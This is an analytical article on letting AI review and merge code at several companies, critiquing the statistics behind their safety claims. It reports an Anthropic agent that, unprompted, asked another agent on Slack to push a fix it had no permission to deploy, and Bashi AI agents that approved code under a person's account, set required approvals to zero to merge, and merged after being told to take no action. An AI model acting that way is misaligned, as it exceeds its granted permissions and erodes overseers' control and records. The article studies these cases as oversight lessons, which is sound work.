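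The absence of reverts among unreviewed changes is much weaker evidence that they were as safe as reviewed ones. If their true revert rate had been 0.39%, the same as in the reviewed group, Vercel would have expected 2.6 reverts and had about a 7% chance of seeing none. The 0.39% is also a rough estimate based on only two reverts, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.1% to 1.4%.

Both of the reverts among the 1,184 low-risk changes were in the group of 513 that had been reviewed. If review made no difference, that would happen by chance about 19% of the time, so the data don't show that unreviewed changes were safer. They also don't rule out that unreviewed changes were worse. Even if developers tended to revert unreviewed changes 2.7 times as often as reviewed ones, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group 5% of the time. Vercel's statement that skipping review made "no measurable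 difference" is accurate, but an experiment of this size could only have detected a large difference.

How strongly a clean result favours a lower revert rate depends on which rates are being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for this in safety tests of AI models, and the same formula applies here. After 671 clean changes, someone who had been undecided between revert rates of 1% and 0.5% should favour the lower rate by about 29 to 1. Someone who had been undecided between 0.1% and 0.05% should favour the lower rate by only 1.4 to 1, because a clean result was likely at either rate.

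Ruling out rare failures therefore takes very large samples. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 299 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. At Vercel's current pace of roughly 230 unreviewed merges a week, reaching 2,995 would take about 13 weeks with no reverts.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Code changes often aren't independent, since one misunderstanding in a coding agent can produce the same fault in many places. Drift can also make the old bound irrelevant. Vercel monitors its revert and rollback rates for signs of drift, though sampled audits would also catch faults that nobody has reverted.

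### Defects that nobody reverts

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm, how many patients it followed, and for how long. Vercel gives the number of changes, but not how long it watched each one after the merge. Counting reverts was also a fairly crude way to detect faults, because a change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it.

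Correcting a faulty change is often easier than reverting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days. It used human annotators and a language model to decide which later repairs to the same files fixed a fault that the original change had introduced. It found such a fix for 4.5% of the pull requests, and about half of the fixes came within a week. At that rate, Vercel's 671 changes would have led to about 30 fixes and still no reverts. The true number is probably lower, since Vercel had already removed the high-risk changes, but a revert count would miss any such fixes.

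Some faults take far longer to notice. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux operating system and found that they went unnoticed for an average of 2.1 years. People usually notice a broken web page much sooner. The personal-data leak at Customer.io is more like the Linux bugs, because nothing visibly breaks.

Reverts can also overstate the problem. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that developers sometimes undo sound code because they have redesigned something. The reviewed group had only two reverts, so if one was for this reason, the group's measured failure rate is twice the true rate.

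Vercel's reviewers formally requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would have requested changes on about six of the 671 unreviewed pull requests, or about 14 if the 0.9% refers to all low-risk pull requests and not just the reviewed ones. Many such requests concern style or naming, so they aren't a count of defects, but the rate suggests that some unreviewed code merged in a form that a colleague would have sent back.

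### Why voluntary review may bias the comparison

Vercel didn't randomly assign the 513 reviewed changes that it calls its control group. Some teams preferred to keep reviewing, and engineers could ask for a review at any time. They were probably more likely to ask when they felt unsure about a change. If so, the reviewed group would contain the harder changes, and equal revert rates could mean that review had made those changes as safe as the easy ones.

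The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Teams that choose to review may write better code and test it more thoroughly, in which case their changes would have done well without a reviewer. Vercel hasn't published enough about the two groups to show which effect was larger.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how much this kind of difference can matter. At the company it studied, developers opened a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. This was mostly because they were busier, rather than because the code was worse. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often, which defects would not explain. The remaining difference of 0.3 points was well within chance.

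Vercel could avoid the problem by requiring review for a random sample of low-risk changes. Even then, the experiment would measure only the effect of review as Vercel's engineers practise it. Reviewers left no comments on 70% of the voluntary reviews, so some of the reviewed changes may have had little more scrutiny than the unreviewed ones.

### Results from Intercom and Customer.io

Other companies have published similar results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, lets AI approve more than 19% of the pull requests in its two main codebases, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Its system verifies more than the one Vercel describes. Separate agents check whether a change matches its stated purpose, whether its logic is correct and whether it is safe, and they don't approve large changes. In one test on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line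 wording change. The engineers assumed this was a mistake, then found that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the program.

Before relying on these agents, Intercom tested them on past changes and had people label the results, according to AI Engineer's *How Building with AI Can Double the Throughput of Your Engineering Team* (2026), a summary of a talk by an Intercom engineer. A pilot of just over 100 AI-approved changes then produced no reverts. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 Claude-written changes reached customers without human approval, but Intercom gives no revert count for them.

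At Customer.io, AI approves over 60% of pull requests, and the median merge time for those fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Bates reports more than 500 AI-approved changes over three months with no production incidents. The rule of three gives an upper bound on each company's failure rate.

| Company | AI-approved changes | Failure counted | Failures | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 671 | Revert | 0 | 0.45% |
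| Intercom (pilot) | Just over 100 | Revert | 0 | About 3% |
| Customer.io | Just over 500 | Production incident | 0 | About 0.6% |

Customer.io's bound is almost as low as Vercel's, but it covers a much rarer kind of failure, since most faulty changes never cause an incident. If one AI-approved change in 1,000 caused an incident, Customer.io would still have had about a 61% chance of seeing none in 500. Bates doesn't give an incident rate for human-approved changes, so we can't tell whether zero was better than usual.

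Intercom also reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend code (the part that runs on the company's servers) and 5.39% of human-written backend code. For the frontend, which users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. But these figures compare who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents are involved in over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and AI approves about 19%, so people must have approved most of the AI-written code. The small amount of code that people still write by hand may also be unusually difficult or urgent work.

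The gap is much smaller in open-source projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found revert rates of 1.1% for Claude Code's commits (saved sets of changes) and 1.6% for human ones, while another agent, OpenHands, had a higher rate than people did. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted fixes instead of reverts and found that, overall, the odds of a merged change later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people in the same projects. Intercom's tenfold difference is therefore probably due in large part to which work people kept for themselves, and it is very weak evidence about whether AI approval is safe.

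North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, reports no reverts or incidents from AI-approved changes at Rewind, a backup company, after one week of live use. The result is hard to interpret because the company doesn't say how many changes it covers. Rewind merged about 40 pull requests a day, and the AI approved around 40% of those it reviewed, so the number of AI-approved changes was probably not much over 100. The upper bound on their revert rate would then be about 3%, nearly twice Vercel's usual rate for all changes. North describes the numbers as directional and the sample as small.

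## Meta's RADAR and automatic merging at scale

Vercel, Intercom and Rewind had too few unreviewed changes to measure rare failures, but Meta has far more. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* reports that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At this scale, the main difficulty is finding a fair comparison group.

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its developers were producing more code than their colleagues had time to read. In one year, significant lines of code per human-merged change rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as much code as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51). Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes per developer to AI agents.

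In early 2021, the median change spent only a few hours in review, according to Meta (2022), although the slowest quarter could take up to a day. By the time of the RADAR study, a falling share of changes got a review within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### The path of one change

Meta's RACER tool assigns routine code maintenance to an AI agent. To remove a function that no program uses, for example, the agent follows a *runbook*, a stored prompt with instructions and limits for one kind of change. It deletes the function in an isolated environment, runs checks and submits the change. At the time of the study, about 3,000 RACER changes a week reached Meta's code, 59% of them without human revision.

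RADAR first checks the source of the change. This one came from a runbook, so RADAR checks whether that runbook is allowed to merge changes without a reviewer and whether it has reached its daily limit. RADAR also checks that the change doesn't touch code that Meta has excluded.

The change then gets a *Diff Risk Score*, a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely the change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). RADAR compares the score with a percentile threshold. At P20, only the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can continue. Meta developed the score so that low-risk changes could go ahead during code freezes, when most merging stops. According to Meta (2025), the company has since found many other uses for the score, including choosing tests and reviewers.

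Next, a language model sorts each part of the code change into categories that Meta considers safe, such as dead code removal, formatting, logging and documentation. It also looks for risk signals, including logic errors, performance problems, security holes and large structural changes. The model can approve the change only if it finds no risk signal and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. This rating isn't a measured probability, and Meta doesn't report how often changes rated 8 turned out to be faulty, so it is hard to tell how strict the requirement is.

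The change must also pass deterministic checks, such as builds and automated tests, which don't depend on a language model's judgment.

If every stage succeeds, RADAR waits for a set time and then merges the change. A person can reject it during the wait, but nobody has to look at it. If any stage fails, the change goes to a human reviewer. Meta also releases merged code in steps, so engineers can spot a problem and roll the change back before it reaches everyone. A company without staged releases and extensive tests could get considerably worse results from the same rules.

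### Permission by track record

Vercel's classifier evaluates a change mainly by its contents. RADAR also uses the change's source, and Meta can give two runbooks different permissions even if they make identical changes. To merge without a reviewer, a runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. It also needs a minimum number of merged changes, though Meta doesn't publish the number.

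Each runbook has its own daily cap, from 10 to 2,000 changes, and its own risk threshold. Meta sets the threshold at P50 for approved runbooks with strong safety records and at P20 for the others. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

The minimum number matters because 60 days without an incident is much better evidence for a busy runbook than for a quiet one. A runbook that merged 10 changes a day would have 600 clean changes, so by the rule of three the upper bound on its incident rate would be 0.5%. If Meta then raised its cap to 2,000 changes a day, that bound would correspond to ten incidents a day. After 60 clean days at the higher volume, the bound would fall to 0.0025%, or one incident every 20 days. It therefore makes sense to raise a cap gradually.

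Another problem with using the record to justify automated release is that a new runbook builds its record while people still review its changes, so the record reflects both the runbook and its reviewers. If reviewers stopped the worst changes, the incident count would be lower than it would have been without review. Meta's limit on human rejections partly corrects for this. But once most of a runbook's changes merge automatically, people have fewer chances to reject them, and the rejection rate becomes less informative.

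Meta treats other sources differently, depending on how predictable their changes are.

| Source | What Meta vets in advance | Checks on each change |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic transformation | The transformation itself | Standard exclusions, but no risk score or AI review |
| AI-generated transformation | The tool's configuration | Risk score and AI review |
| RACER runbook | The runbook and its 60-day record | Risk score, AI review and daily cap |
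| Person | The author's role, experience and on-call team | Risk score, AI review and blocked files |

A deterministic transformation applies a fixed rule, such as replacing every call to an old function with a call to a new one. Someone who has checked the rule knows what it will do to each piece of code, so Meta gives blanket approval to the changes the rule makes. The rule may still be wrong for a case nobody thought of, and the same mistake could then appear in thousands of places. When a language model writes the changes, the same instructions can produce different code each time, so approving the instructions is not enough and RADAR checks every change.

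Regardless of the source's record, RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code, code that requires additional reviews, or systems that fall under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate financial reporting. It also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", because Meta wants people to oversee changes to its testing systems. This precaution is sensible because an agent that can weaken a test can get faulty code past it, but a runbook with a different name could still edit tests.

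For code that people submit, RADAR has two levels of approval. The lower level lets the author merge immediately, and a colleague reviews the code afterwards. The higher level removes that later review. By default, only the 5% of changes with the lowest predicted risk can qualify for either. Meta also requires authors to belong to an on-call team, so someone is responsible if the code fails at night.

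Organisations within Meta can change many of these settings. One has relaxed the risk threshold for automated changes so far that the risk score effectively no longer filters them, and relies on the AI review instead. RADAR's overall results therefore combine several release policies, and Meta doesn't report results for each one.

### What the safety figures measure

At its peak, RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes in a day. Meta reports that their revert rate was one third of the rate for changes outside RADAR, and their production incident rate was one fiftieth. In a sample this large, chance is very unlikely to explain either difference.

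Meta publishes the ratios without the rates or counts behind them. It calculates them from all 535,290 changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those probably went to human reviewers and merged later, while others may never have merged. If Meta counted only failures among the 331,720 automatic merges but divided by all reviewed changes, the true ratios would be 1.6 times as high, or about 0.54 for reverts and one in 31 for incidents. Both would still be impressive, but the revert rate would be much closer to that of ordinary changes.

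A bigger problem is that RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, and the comparison group contains the changes it turned away. The Diff Risk Score alone could produce a large difference. Meta gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 changes cause an incident:

| | Changes | Changes causing an incident | Incident rate |
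|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

A flagged change is about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. This would be true even if a person reviewed every change in both groups.

At P50, RADAR considers only the safer half of changes, not the whole unflagged 90%, so the 13.5 doesn't estimate RADAR's own selection effect. If incidents become more common as the score rises, the safer half contains at most five ninths of the 40 unflagged incidents, or about 22. The riskier half would then have at least 3.5 times the incident rate of the safer half.

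The difference could be larger than in this example. If the safer half contained only two of the 100 incidents, its rate would be about one fiftieth of the other half's, and the score alone would explain Meta's result. Meta doesn't publish how many incidents the safer half contained. The score wouldn't have to be that accurate, though, because RADAR also excludes sensitive code and runbooks with recent incidents.

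So the incident ratio can't show whether removing human review made these changes safer or more dangerous. Suppose the changes RADAR now accepts had, under human review, caused incidents at one hundredth the rate of other changes. If removing review doubled their rate, Meta would observe a ratio of one fiftieth. It would observe the same ratio if their rate had started at one twenty-fifth that of other changes and RADAR had halved it.

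The engineers acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. They also note that developers often fix a fault without declaring an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused an incident. Neither ratio measures whether the code remains easy to maintain. Reviews also spread knowledge of the code among colleagues, and the engineers warn that colleagues could learn less this way as RADAR covers more changes.

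A footnote in the paper gives more direct evidence than the ratio about the effect of removing review. Its wording is ambiguous, but it seems to mean that experts at Meta examined every incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed. Meta also doesn't say how many incidents the experts examined, and their conclusion would be much stronger evidence if it covered 200 incidents rather than five.

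Meta could properly measure the effect of skipping human review by sending a random share of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers, which Phamous and colleagues did not do in their comparison at Vercel. If developers reverted 0.4% of reviewed low-risk changes, about 6,000 changes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a revert rate twice as high among unreviewed changes. At its peak of 25,000 reviews a day and its recent approval rate of about 60%, RADAR would approve enough changes for both groups in one day, though Meta would have to wait longer to see which were reverted. Incidents are probably much rarer than reverts, so a test of their rate would need many more changes.

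### Relaxing the risk threshold

During the rollout, Meta raised RADAR's risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of changes that could pass this stage. In the last seven days of the study, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Meta concludes that the looser threshold increased automation "without degrading safety".

The published figures don't support much of that conclusion. Meta gives no approval rate from before the change, so the size of the increase is unknown. The safety figures are the same one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 reviewed changes. They combine changes from before and after the move, so they could fail to show a rise in incidents afterward.

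The incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would be more useful, because these are the changes the new threshold let in. If their rate were four times that of the safest quarter, and the two groups were the same size, the overall rate would rise to 2.5 times its previous level. RADAR's changes could still look very safe compared with the high-risk changes outside it. Meta also changed other parts of RADAR during the rollout, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the threshold's effect either.

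### How much time RADAR saves

Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure must mean something else. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets it as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. If human-reviewed changes instead took 330% longer, they took 4.3 times as long, and the reduction was about 77%. Meta doesn't publish either median in hours, so readers can't tell which interpretation is correct.

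Either way, removing the reviewer probably accounts for only part of the time saved. Meta found that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Since review is only part of the process, that cut can shorten the whole process for a given change by at most 35%. At least half of the reported saving would then have another cause, such as simpler code that needs less revision. This calculation is rough because medians don't add up exactly, but it suggests that RADAR's changes would have been faster than average even with a human reviewer.

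Meta calls its method a "difference in differences style" comparison. Such a comparison measures how much one group changed relative to another, which can remove differences that existed from the start. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, and Meta doesn't publish the full model that would let outsiders assess this.

### PyTorch's GreenLight

RADAR doesn't approve changes to open-source code at Meta, but PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building AI models, now has a system called GreenLight. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (November 2026) describes it as an open-source version of RADAR. GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from PyTorch's maintainers, the people responsible for parts of the code.

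In its May playbook for AI coding, PyTorch (2026) explained that RADAR depends on trust in the author. Meta knows who its employees are and can find them when something breaks. But anyone can submit code to an open-source project, and a stranger on GitHub could keep rewriting a malicious change until the AI reviewer accepted it. PyTorch therefore planned to limit automatic approval to maintainers who already had the right to approve changes to the files in question. It aimed to speed up changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging.

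Maintainer status is also a kind of permission based on track record, but people decide whether to grant it. To become a maintainer of PyTorch's build and testing code, a candidate must have at least six merged commits in that area, including one from the past six months, and existing maintainers then vote (PyTorch, 2026). Six commits is a short record compared with a runbook's, but the maintainers can also consider what they know about the person.

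A person must still approve code from outside contributors. The tool described in PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) can then update the pull request and call an AI model to fix problems. The model works only on code that a person has read, which makes it harder for an outsider to give it hidden instructions. But mergedog treats its own commits as trusted, so a late repair may merge without anyone reading it.

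In May, PyTorch said it did not accept unreviewed AI-generated code, which it called "slop", in its main repository. GreenLight can be consistent with that position, because PyTorch also expects authors who use AI instead of writing code by hand to read and take responsibility for every line. If a maintainer does so, GreenLight removes only the second human reader. But an AI approval can't show that the author read the code, and a maintainer in a hurry may rely on the AI reviewer to find the mistakes.

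PyTorch allows experiments with code that nobody has read line by line, but in May it kept them all in separate repositories. Each needs an owner who answers for the code and reviews its overall design. The code must also sit behind an interface that a person designed, so that developers can discard and rewrite it without disturbing the rest of the system. PyTorch was willing to consider allowing unreviewed code in the main repository only if a program called a verifier checked whether each result was correct. People would have to review the verifier, but a bug in the unread code would then matter less, because the verifier should reject any wrong result.

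## Approvals by AI agents at Anthropic and Bashi AI

Anthropic, like Meta, lets AI review and merge some changes to its products. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has described the controls on this process. Agents at Bashi AI, a London startup, also approved code, but they used the technical lead's GitHub account, so GitHub recorded the approvals as the lead's own.

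### Where people approve code at Anthropic

Clinton reports in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merges a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be a peak, because a chart reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) shows about 17,000 a day early in the month and a high of 30,401 on the 9th. Reading 30,000 changes a day for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or the full eight-hour day of 625 reviewers.

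Clinton writes that engineers own "final approval", but also that Claude merges more than half of all code, through an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack. Both can be true when a person approves a change and leaves the agent to merge it. But Clinton also mentions "automated approvals" and code that Claude both reviews and merges, so some changes must take effect without a person approving them. For those changes, engineers own final approval only in the sense that they decided what AI may approve and remain accountable for what it approves.

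Claude is the only reviewer for some changes to the "outer layers" of Claude Code. Each critical part of the program has a code owner, an engineer who must approve every change to it. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, two members of the Claude Code team, described this process in a July interview with Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*.

| Decision | Who approves |
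|---|---|
| Launch of a project that Claude rates as low-risk | The project's own team |
| Change to regulated or critical code | A person |
| Change to the core of Claude Code | The code owner |
| Change to some outer parts of Claude Code | Claude alone |
| Change checked by an AI reviewer that is still on trial | A person |

Anthropic hasn't published how many changes fall into each group or what share of merged changes had no human approval. The 80% that Claude writes and the "more than half" that it merges don't measure that share.

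The rules also seem to have loosened during 2026. In March, Anthropic's AI reviewer could comment on a pull request but not approve it, which was "still a human call" according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Anthropic recommends a similar process to customers in *AI in the PR review loop*, where the AI's findings neither approve nor block a change and a code owner must still approve it. In an undated article, O'Reilly reports Wu's view that engineers should, for now, understand every line an agent writes. Claude could still be the only reviewer under that standard if the engineer who requested the change reads it, but Anthropic hasn't said how often this happens.

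### How Anthropic checks its AI reviewers

Anthropic's controls start before the pull request. Claude receives the company's security guidelines and checks its code for common vulnerabilities as it writes. It works on remote machines that can connect only to approved addresses, so an attacker who plants an instruction in a file has few places to send stolen data.

When Claude opens a pull request, several AI agents review it. Each has one narrow task and can look up past incidents. Conventional security scanners also run. Another set of tests checks rules that must always hold, for example that one user can never read another user's data. These tests can trigger an additional human review.

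Clinton argues that several narrow reviewers work better than one general reviewer because they don't share blind spots and can catch each other's mistakes. This is probably too optimistic, because reviewers that all run on Claude models may miss the same faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of a certain kind of fault. If their misses are unrelated, only 0.8% of these faults will get past all three, but if they miss the same ones, 20% will. Narrow tasks also limit how well the reviewers can catch each other's mistakes, since an agent that checks only database queries is unlikely to notice a mistake in how the program stores passwords.

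A new AI reviewer begins in what Clinton calls shadow mode. It posts comments, people make the decisions, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. These planted changes are a particularly useful test because the team already knows the reviewer should object to them. Comparing the reviewer's judgments with people's decisions is less reliable than in a strict shadow mode, where people wouldn't see its comments before deciding. Some of their agreement may just mean that they followed its advice.

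The Claude Code team took more than six months to reach its current arrangement. It began with human review of everything, then dropped human review for groups of files where, in Wu's words, AI review was "catching 100% of the issues". The strength of this evidence depends on the number of issues. If there were 50, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the share of similar issues that the AI would miss. The count also excludes any issue that nobody found. When a change causes an incident, the team adds the change to a set of test cases for the AI reviewer. It reruns the whole set before adopting a new model, which guards against one form of drift.

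After release, Anthropic relies on logs and sampled audits. It logs every automated approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. The weighting puts human attention where a fault would do most harm, but the raw result then overstates or understates the true error rate, so auditors have to correct for it. Suppose AI approves 10,000 changes, and auditors check 20% of the riskier ones and 1% of the rest:

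| | Changes | Audited | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 200 | 6 | 30 |
| Lower risk | 9,000 | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 7 | 130 |

The auditors found faults in 2.4% of the changes they read, but the estimated rate for all 10,000 changes is 1.3%. Most of that estimate comes from a single fault in the lower-risk group, so it is very uncertain. Clinton gives neither Anthropic's sampling rate nor the number of faults its auditors have found. The number of faults would be the most direct evidence of how well automated approval works there.

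### Anthropic's evidence for the new reviews

Clinton gives two other results. The first is that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic had already published both numbers in March, when people still made every approval decision, so they cover AI's use as an additional reader but not the period after it began to approve changes alone.

The increase is fairly encouraging evidence for using AI as an additional reader. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the AI's findings as incorrect, although they may not bother to mark findings they ignore. In one case, the AI flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer later said they would have missed it.

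The size of the increase is harder to interpret, partly because larger changes get more comments. The AI had findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. If agents also made the average pull request larger, the share with comments would have risen even if the reviewer was no better than before. Also, a comment prevents a fault only if it is correct and someone acts on it.

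For the second result, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and judged that the new automated checks would have caught about a third of them. This is good evidence that the checks can find some serious bugs that the old process missed. It doesn't show that the checks can replace people, because bugs that people caught never became incidents and so aren't in the sample.

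Suppose, for illustration, that a program would have had 100 serious bugs and human reviewers caught 90 of them. The other ten caused incidents, and the AI catches three of those. If the AI would also have caught 80 of the 90 that people found, the totals are:

| Reviewers | Bugs caught | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 90 | 10 |
| AI alone | 83 | 17 |
| People and AI | 93 | 7 |

Adding the AI reduces the number of missed bugs by three, but replacing people with it increases the number by seven. If the AI would have caught all 90, it would miss no more bugs alone than with people. Anthropic could find out which case is closer to the truth by running the AI on old pull requests in which human reviewers found serious bugs.

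The estimate may also be too high. Anthropic's review agents can look up past incidents, and the Claude Code team tests its reviewer on the changes that caused them. A reviewer with access to an incident report should find the same bug again, but that is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. A fairer test would use only incidents that happened after the last update to the reviewer and its records. Clinton doesn't say whether Anthropic did this, or how many incidents it examined. If the reviewer had found 10 bugs out of 30, the 95% interval would run from about 19% to 51%.

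Clinton also cites Intercom, where deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%, but people still approved most of the changes behind that result. As with auto mode, Anthropic sells the product it is evaluating. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Ship, another set of reviewing agents, in November.

### An agent that asked another agent to push a fix

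One of Anthropic's agents responds to alerts about the company's live systems. It reads the logs, works out the cause, writes a report and sometimes writes code to fix the bug. Anthropic only allows it to create documents, post in company chat channels and read the logs of live systems, so it can't deploy a fix.

After Anthropic upgraded the model behind this agent, the agent messaged another Claude agent on Slack, without being told to, and asked it to push the fix. The second agent could write code, so the request could have led to a change that the first agent had no permission to make. The fix still had to pass a human review, where Anthropic caught it.

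Each of the first agent's permissions looks harmless on its own. Posting in a chat channel normally produces only a message. But if a second agent reads the channel and follows requests in it, the first agent can request anything the second can do. If the second can instruct a third, the first may gain access to the third agent's permissions as well. In computer security, a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of a less privileged one is called a *confused deputy*.

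To establish what each agent can bring about, an organisation therefore has to list the agent's own permissions, the other agents it can contact and the requests those agents will carry out, then follow the chains to the end. It can break a chain by blocking the messages, or by having the receiving agent check who made the request and refuse anything the sender could not do itself. Claude Code's auto mode applies a related check when an agent hands a task to a subagent, but the two agents in this case were separate and communicated over an ordinary workplace channel.

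Clinton concludes that a company should limit an agent's access and actions, and not depend on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. In the upgrade, for example, the permissions stayed the same, but the new model used them in a way that Anthropic hadn't anticipated and that tests on the older model could easily have missed. Agents at Anthropic now routinely talk to each other on Slack, and the company logs their messages and raises alerts when the agents behave unexpectedly.

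The human review gave protection without anyone having to predict this route. There would have been no such protection if the fix had been in code that AI may approve alone. A company that removes human approval for a group of files should therefore consider every agent that can cause a change to those files, including agents without permission to edit them.

### The audit of Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that helps lenders analyse companies' financial documents. It has three engineers and was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects customer data. To show that it controlled changes to its software, Bashi AI required every change to have a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's before it could enter the main branch.

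Adam Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged code. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined what GitHub's records could prove about this arrangement.

The audit covered 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. A script first checked whether each one had met the company's rule. It looked for an approval of the exact final version, given by another account before the merge, and ignored approvals that the reviewer had replaced or GitHub had dismissed. It then checked that the latest run of the required test to start before the merge had also passed before the merge.

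These details of timing and version can change the result. On 14 October, an agent merged seven linked pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request in the chain, so six of the seven approvals were for versions that no longer existed. Tests on the new versions started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. Someone who only counted approvals and passing tests would have found nothing wrong. The rule didn't cover working branches, and the combined change got a new approval and a passing test before it entered the main branch.

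Manji then searched the saved transcripts of about 2,240 agent sessions for commands that approved or merged a pull request, and matched those commands to GitHub events by time. To count as a match, a direct command had to come no more than ten minutes before the event, and a script that waited for tests no more than four hours before. In a manual check of 15 approvals and 15 merges, 29 of the 30 matches were correct.

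From 3 October, when the company began enforcing the rule without exceptions, all 263 merges into the main branch complied with it (leaving aside automatic updates to outside software). They fall into three groups:

| Account that approved | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | Another engineer's | 7 |
| Only Manji's, through an agent | An engineer's | 71 |

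In the third group, 27% of the total, an agent had submitted every valid approval through Manji's account. For 57 of these 71 merges, the code also carried marks showing that an agent had helped write it. GitHub's record was the same as if one engineer had written the code and another had approved it. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

### Why the record could not show who decided

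Manji might read a change, decide to accept it and tell a session to submit the approval, or a session might review and approve the change without Manji looking at it. GitHub stores the same information in both cases: the account, the version, the verdict and the time. The transcripts also show that an agent issued the command and reviewed the code, but they can't show what Manji had read or thought about.

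Both kinds of approval happened, but Manji kept no record of which was which. Nobody can now establish who decided each of the 71 approvals, and the number made without any human decision could be much smaller than 71.

The other 192 merges cannot reliably be counted as human decisions either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer said that agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. A human makes that decision, but a person who checks only the agents' findings may miss problems the agents overlooked.

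GitHub's approval status can also leave out a reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two pull requests but wrote in the approval text that someone had to fix a misleading figure first. The merge rule checks only whether a pull request is approved, so both merged without the fix. A reviewer who wants to set a condition has to request changes and approve once they are made.

The shared account also had permission to change the rule, which caused a more serious problem. On 29 September, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during what the company had recorded as an emergency, scripts turned enforcement off before individual merges and on again afterwards. Between 28 September and 2 October, 18 of 59 merges lacked the required approval, and four of those also lacked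 a passing test.

Written instructions were a weak substitute for permissions here as well. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it to do research and take no action. Manji later counted 45 standing corrections to the agents' behaviour, 35 of which existed only as text for future sessions to read.

Bashi AI is a small company, and the period with full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, managed the two engineers who answered questions about their reviews, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The 27% figure therefore can't be assumed to be typical of other companies. The main finding doesn't depend on that figure, because any organisation that lets agents use people's accounts will have the same gap in its records, however few such approvals it has.

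### Separate identities for agents

If each agent had its own GitHub account, GitHub would record the agent's approvals under its name, and an auditor could count them directly. But an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so an agent could still satisfy a rule that requires only approval from someone other than the author.

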